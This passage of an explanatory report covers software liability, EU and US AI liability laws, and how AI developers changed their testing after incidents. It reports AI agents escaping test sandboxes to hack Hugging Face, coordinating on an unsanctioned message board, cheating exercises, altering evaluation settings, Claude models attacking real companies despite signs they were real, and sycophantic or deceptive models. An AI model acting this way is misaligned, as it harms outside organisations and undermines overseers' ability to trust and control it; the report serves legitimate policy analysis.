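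These expenses exclude most of the harm to customers and passengers, and may also exclude revenue that CrowdStrike gave up to keep its customers. Even so, a company that expected to lose $178m in this way once in 20 years could justify spending nearly $9m a year on testing to prevent it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, regulates both testing before sale and repair afterwards instead of leaving them to vendors' own incentives. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU but exempts some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. A separate law, the EU Product Liability Directive, covers damages for harm.

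Before sale, a manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and design the product to address them. It cannot sell a product with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, and the default settings must be secure. For most products, the manufacturer can certify compliance itself, but some higher-risk products need an outside assessment.

After sale, the manufacturer must keep testing the product's security and fix vulnerabilities without delay, generally with free updates. This duty lasts at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If the manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide more details within 72 hours. It must file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

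Under the act as adopted, the reporting duties were to start on September 11, 2026 and most other duties on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers that break the main rules face fines of up to €15m or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The pre-sale rules resemble the standard in Lam's model, which also focuses on known threats because a regulator can check for them. A ban on known vulnerabilities would not by itself have stopped the CrowdStrike update, since the company did not know about the fault. The broader duties to assess risks and test regularly might have helped, but a regulator would find it harder to judge whether a manufacturer had done enough to meet them.

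Like a compulsory recall, the duty to provide patches could encourage more testing before sale by firms that would otherwise leave flaws unfixed, such as the maker of a cheap internet-connected camera. The effect should be smaller for large software companies, which already patch most serious flaws.

Products first sold before December 11, 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Researchers could compare the flaws found in similar products launched before and after that date, counting only flaws present at release. They would need to watch for manufacturers that rush products to market before the deadline.

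## AI incidents and the changes developers made to testing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Most people use these models over the internet, through services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the models run on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore replace a faulty model for every user within about a day, whereas car makers struggle to get three quarters of recalled vehicles repaired.

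After the main incidents of 2025 and 2026, developers added tests or monitoring aimed at the failure that had just occurred. They usually did so before anyone had sued them, except where chatbots had allegedly harmed users. In some of the most serious incidents, AI models broke into other companies' systems during pre-release testing, and one developer first responded by stopping those tests.

### How developers evaluate a frontier model

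An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new version of ChatGPT's model went through at the time:

- automated tests on fixed sets of questions, in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff use the model and judge its behaviour;
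- safety tests, mainly of whether a malicious user could get dangerous help from it;
- for the most capable models, tests of whether they could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave;
- a trial with a small number of users, whose reactions the company compares with reactions to the existing version.

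Only some of these tests could stop a release. In spring 2025, OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) mostly to track progress.

Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. A fixed list of questions reveals little about how an agent will behave after several hours of work, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated use, and audits that deliberately look for bad behaviour. Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. One simulation in OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

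### What a developer can do after release

The quickest remedy is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. Retraining changes the model itself but takes longer. In the meantime, the developer can rewrite the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, or add a classifier, a separate program that blocks certain requests and actions. The developer can also restrict access, for example by excluding children, or shut the model down.

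Developers can shut down a model even before release, because they use new models in their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had taken down "a well loved system" for further testing, even though doing so hindered its own research somewhat.

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download and run a copy. The developer can release a better version but cannot retrieve or change those copies, as a commentator at the Marketing AI Institute pointed out after OpenAI's 2025 rollback.

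As in the earlier worked example, testing is worth more to a firm that cannot repair its product after release. By that reasoning, a developer that publishes its model's weights should test more than one that keeps its model on its own servers. This holds only if the developer has to pay for harm done with copies of its model.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

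OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and had noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took around 24 hours.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new score weakened the score that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

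OpenAI did not test the new version for sycophancy before release. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured how much users liked the answers, which was much the same thing that had caused the problem.

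On May 2, OpenAI announced several changes to its tests:

- It was adding evaluations of sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial had gone well.
- Some new versions would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give feedback.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.

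OpenAI announced these changes only four days after it began the rollback, so a lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted them. Public criticism and a wish to keep users' trust are better explanations. Commercial incentives had also favored releasing the update, since the people who tried it liked it.

OpenAI added that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, and that it would keep fixing problems quickly. Economists expect a company to behave roughly this way when repairs are cheap, improving its tests but still relying on users to reveal some defects.

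### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, inside sandboxes (computing environments meant to be isolated from the outside world). The agents got out and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, which has the same title, describes agents that found a way to cheat on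 the exercises within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to do well in the test, not to harm the company.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused work on Astra for two weeks and held back a larger training run, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one large run restarted on August 28, after OpenAI had set stricter safety and security requirements for its training environments.

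In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out when the company would disclose misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. It included six reports covering the previous six months. Such reporting gives outsiders more information but does not itself require another test.

The clearest change to testing came in October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) stated that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published a week earlier, confirms that this was new, reporting that OpenAI's monitoring system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when METR and Redwood researchers began testing it. Monitoring counts as pre-release testing because it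 can reveal dangerous behaviour before release, although it covers only the situations that arise in training.

#### Lawsuits, regulators and OpenAI's own interests

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued on November 16. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security at OpenAI (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta described it as one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

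California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. The state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

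OpenAI made all the changes described above before California sued, so the suit cannot have caused them. The company might have been responding to the prospect of a suit, because it had known for months that state officials were looking into the matter. But Altman said it was slowing down because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI also had a practical reason to act. On July 19, five agents ran commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*. A developer whose agents interfere with its tests cannot rely on the results, whether or not anyone sues. The need for reliable tests probably explains the pauses in training better than fear of paying damages does. The new reporting framework looks more like a response to outside pressure, since it mainly benefits people outside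 the company.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day the company had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

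In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment, built by an outside company, connected to the internet.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
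|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour | Repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
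| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the company was real |

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but changed its mind after rerunning parts of them with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. The company's audits before release had not revealed that the problem was this severe.

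#### Safer tests and new tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions under which tests resumed. A classifier now blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts staff. Outside testers must check the environment is isolated, confirm the exercise can be solved, tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run.

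These measures make testing safer but not necessarily more thorough. However, Anthropic also added pre-release evaluations that recreate the incidents. One is a misconfigured exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted area. In a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well such results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

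If Mythos 5 misbehaved in 80% of runs, two runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The test would therefore have been easy to run but, like CrowdStrike's missing test, it was hard to think of. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one of those runs. Anthropic had generally used automated tools to review a sample of transcripts after the tests, and had monitored only some high-risk evaluations as they ran.

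#### Why Anthropic looked

The first three incidents affected three organisations. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have sued over them. If Anthropic had cared only about liability, it would have had a reason not to search, like the firms in the earlier models that prefer not to investigate a risk.

Anthropic said it began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It may also have wanted to protect its reputation, because an incident would have looked much worse if someone else had uncovered it later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did report a separate incident with Mythos 5 on August 4. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

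Anthropic's own aims also explain some of its testing, because part of the work began before anyone knew of the incidents. In April 2026, the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies, and it learned from the incidents that it needed to look there next.

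Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. METR's findings should help show whether the new tests address the causes of the incidents or only the exercises that went wrong.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

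In this case OpenAI acted before release, so no user was harmed and no buyer needed a refund. This suggests that OpenAI had changed how it used its tests. In early 2025, it used evaluations of deception mostly to track progress, and it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. In 2026, it stopped a scheduled release because of poor results in alignment tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes checks at three stages. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment before the public gets access. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, though it also released a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

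OpenAI's reasons for shelving the model are hard to separate. California was already investigating the company over agents that had gone beyond their instructions, and a similar incident would have strengthened the state's case. It would also have alarmed customers, who need agents that stay within their authorised tasks. OpenAI said it shelved the model because of its own standard, which it had tightened after the Hugging Face incident, but legal and commercial pressure may have shaped that standard too.

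### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

The evidence that lawsuits have changed developers' behaviour is strongest where a chatbot allegedly harmed its user. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards it. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

In October, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental-health emergencies that do not involve suicide, to its standard tests for future releases. It said it already tested new models for how they respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Of the cases in this section, this one most closely matches the sequence that supporters of liability expect, in which a claim for damages leads to more testing before the next release.

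The timing does not prove that the legal claim caused the changes. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta, the attorney general, had raised the harm to children with OpenAI's leaders and told Bloomberg he was "encouraged" by the company's response. He was also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan at the time, which gave the company another reason to satisfy him. The suit had also attracted wide publicity. Months before it was filed, after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had already recognised that it needed to take more care over people who used ChatGPT for personal advice.

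In October 2024, a mother sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over her son's suicide, and other families also sued. A year later, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A chatbot company can reduce its liability by restricting access, as a drug company can by adding a warning to a label, without testing its models more.

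State governments then began to sue too. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character Technologies as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. It adds that some companies had begun to change their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations. This is direct evidence that the prospect of enforcement affects what companies do, but policies on age limits or data are easier to change than a model.

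Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on June 1, 2026, is closer to a traditional product-liability case. PPC Land (2026) reports that its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, and that the state seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Penalties for 100,000 violations could reach $1bn. According to the Associated Press (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while OpenAI assures users that it is safe. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, so the state still has to prove most of its allegations.

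These cases may give developers more reason to test than the break-ins do. A stored conversation shows exactly what the chatbot wrote and to whom, which makes it easier to trace the harm to the product. A family with that record has far more evidence than most Vioxx patients had, though it does not settle whether the chatbot caused a suicide.

### Whether developers spend more time on testing

A developer that adds new tests may not test more overall, because it may spend less time on its other tests. Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient,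 partly through automation.

Both accounts could be accurate. A computer can run thousands of tests in a day, so a shorter schedule may include more tests than a longer one once did. But people still need time to think of new kinds of failure and to investigate odd results. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, and the warning came from people who had spent time using it.

Some evaluations had become large by 2026, but the figures don't show whether developers devote more time or staff to them. Anthropic had more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs to review, and those that led to break-ins each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI's simulation used 54,000 tasks. There seem to be no comparable public figures for earlier models, or for how many people evaluate each new model.

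Delays are some indirect evidence that developers have become more cautious. OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and shelved a finished model, while Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations and some of its training. Such delays are expensive because competitors release new models every few weeks. But the companies spent part of that time securing their test environments, so they did less extra testing than the length of the delays suggests.

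## Laws and bills that would make AI developers pay for harm

The European Union is about to make AI developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm. The United States has no such federal law, and victims there rely mainly on state law. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on AI liability and testing, but none had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and would have to be reintroduced.

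Most of the laws and bills that compensate victims don't require any tests. Most of those that require tests compensate nobody.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If another company builds the AI into its product, the victim can claim from both companies. If the developer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the developer's representative in the EU. Manufacturers cannot escape this liability through contracts, including the licences that software companies often use for this purpose.

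Only people can claim, not companies. They can recover losses from:

- death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. An airline could not use it to claim for flights cancelled because of a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, and a company in Hugging Face's position could not recover the cost of a break-in. The directive might not cover break-ins during tests anyway, because a developer can defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

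A family would have a better case if a chatbot had harmed their child. The developer might reply that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product under the directive. But according to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answers count as information or as the behaviour of a product.

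#### Defects and updates

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A warning does not make a defective product safe, and under the preamble, manufacturers cannot escape liability by "simply listing all conceivable side effects". Warnings therefore protect AI developers in Europe less than they protect American drug companies.

Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence for software it still controls, and the directive treats it as in control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is therefore liable for harmful updates and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe.

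Supplying an update does not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This should make developers less afraid that fixing a product will look like an admission of fault, a fear Ben-Shahar described for recalls.

The directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead of the developer. Developers that publish a model's weights for free may therefore escape liability, but it could be hard to tell whether a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

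#### Evidence and presumptions

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Because this is difficult with complex technology, the directive helps in several ways:

1. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
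3. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and its evaluation results could help. But a court could also order it to hand over results that show it knew of the problem.

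The third rule could give developers more reason to test. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. If courts treat that duty as a mandatory safety requirement, a developer that skipped a required evaluation might have to prove that its model was not defective.

#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer does not have to pay if even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is not the standard, so extensive testing is no defence if a test it overlooked would have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike could hardly have used this exception, since a single test of the 21st field could have exposed the defect.

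The relevant period includes all the time the manufacturer controls the product. So a developer that still runs a model with a dangerous behaviour may lose the defence if researchers discover a new way to detect that behaviour.

Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product if they can show that this serves the public interest. Some countries think the defence limits victims' protection too much. Removing it would make developers pay for defects that no test could have found. This would compensate more victims but give developers little extra reason to run existing tests.

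#### Reasons for the directive, and its status

EU lawmakers argued that strict liability shares the risks of modern technology fairly and that victims had struggled to prove claims about complex products. They also expected clearer rules to encourage people to adopt AI. The burden may be heaviest for small firms. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian app developer, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive matters more to small software makers than the AI Act does. The directive lets companies that use a small software maker's components agree not to pass claims back to it, but this does not affect victims' rights.

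According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies release after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial modification, including one made through an update, makes them count as new.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date, and at least one will probably be late. Januschewsky reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. People generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law reflects it.

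### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered claims based on fault, so victims would still have had to show that a developer or user of AI had been careless. But courts could have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Both individuals and companies could have made claims, and the proposal could have helped victims of discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. It would have given developers a reason to test, because failing to meet the AI Act's requirements could have counted as fault.

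The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The break-ins by AI agents revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI, so that it would also cover harm done before release. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already has a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

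Another difficulty is deciding who should pay when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed this problem and the case for a new law with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

### Existing American tort law

Americans can already sue AI developers under state tort law, which governs compensation for harm. They can argue that a developer was negligent or, if the court accepts that the AI is a product, that the developer is strictly liable for a defect. Courts have not settled when AI counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against Character Technologies proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

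Testing matters most in a negligence case, where a developer that ran the usual tests has a better defence than one that ran none. Under strict liability, the tests may help show that the product was not defective, but they do not excuse a defect.

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm praised tort law's ability to adapt to new technology. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Criminal law is harder to apply because some offences, including hacking, require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

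### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create a federal right to sue AI developers. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), defines harm much more broadly than the EU directive does, including financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress as well as physical injury and property damage.

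A victim could win by proving any one of the following:

- the developer was careless in designing the product;
- the developer was careless in its instructions or warnings;
- the product did not match a specific promise that the developer had made;
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last of these is strict liability. To win a claim about careless design, the victim would normally have to show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable, safer alternative.

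The bill defines design to include training, testing and auditing, so careless testing could be the basis of a claim, and thorough testing could help a developer defend itself. Following safety regulations would also help but would not guarantee protection. Breaking them would make the product legally defective with respect to the risks they address.

Under the bill, a company that uses or supplies someone else's AI could be made to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would help victims who can't collect from the developer and give business customers a reason to check who they buy from. The bill is less clear about whether a business could claim for its own losses. Its headings mention harm to businesses, but its list of who can sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

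A bill introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley would let victims sue AI companies. The sponsors say it would make companies treat safety as a priority in design. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*).

The AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that happened before it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could be unfair and raise constitutional problems. Covering past harm would compensate more people, but it could not change how much developers tested models they had already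 released.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process. A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would allow claims over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises.

### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June, would shield AI developers from liability if they meet stated conditions. This safe harbour would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI's misreading of a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the conditions.

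To qualify, the developer would have to publish three things before release:

- a model card, which describes the product's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations;
- the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, though it could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- clear guidance for professionals on known weaknesses and suitable uses.

The protection would cover ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness. If it missed the deadline, it could be liable for harm caused by the delay.

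The bill rewards disclosure more than testing. A developer would have to describe its evaluations as rigorously as its competitors do, but the bill sets no minimum number or quality of tests. Between versions, a developer would have to publish an update only if it discovered a weakness, so one that searched less for weaknesses would have less to publish.

According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the RISE Act would give professionals the information to choose AI tools wisely while leaving them responsible for their advice. But a doctor cannot retrain a faulty model, and may be less able than the company that built it to find its defects. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

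### California and New York

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill that combined required testing with liability. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100m to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have needed annual outside audits. The state attorney general could have sought damages and, for a first violation, penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

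Supporters of the bill argued that voluntary promises to test were not enough. Large developers and investors said the bill would discourage innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of how they were used and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation, but the law does not give victims a new right to damages.

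Under SB 53, developers choose most of the tests themselves but can be penalised for breaking their own published plans. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less testing. Supporters, including Anthropic, saw the law as a way to make safety practices public without dictating technical details. Some technology companies and trade groups preferred a federal standard, objecting that separate state rules would be costly to follow.

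Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 1, 2027, it requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, so a single fine might cost less than a large set of evaluations.

### Federal proposals in 2026

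#### Liability for AI agents and other systems

The Hugging Face break-in led to proposals aimed at AI agents, including the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced around October 1, 2026. The bill would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking in civil and criminal courts, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

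The standard for developers resembles negligence. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Tests could show what an agent can do and whether its safeguards work, so they would affect both parts of the case against a developer.

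Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the bill's supporters argued liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Several other Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

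A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help people harmed by a product they never used. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the proposal as draft legislation.

#### Testing, audits and a duty of care

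Other proposals focus on testing. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September they were pressing for a vote.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would require twice-yearly audits of leading developers and block state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from House Democrats, labour unions and consumer groups. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

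Senators from both parties were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty resembles the one in negligence law, but a regulator could enforce it before anyone is hurt. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers had taken those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the senators still disagreed about how far to go.

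#### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

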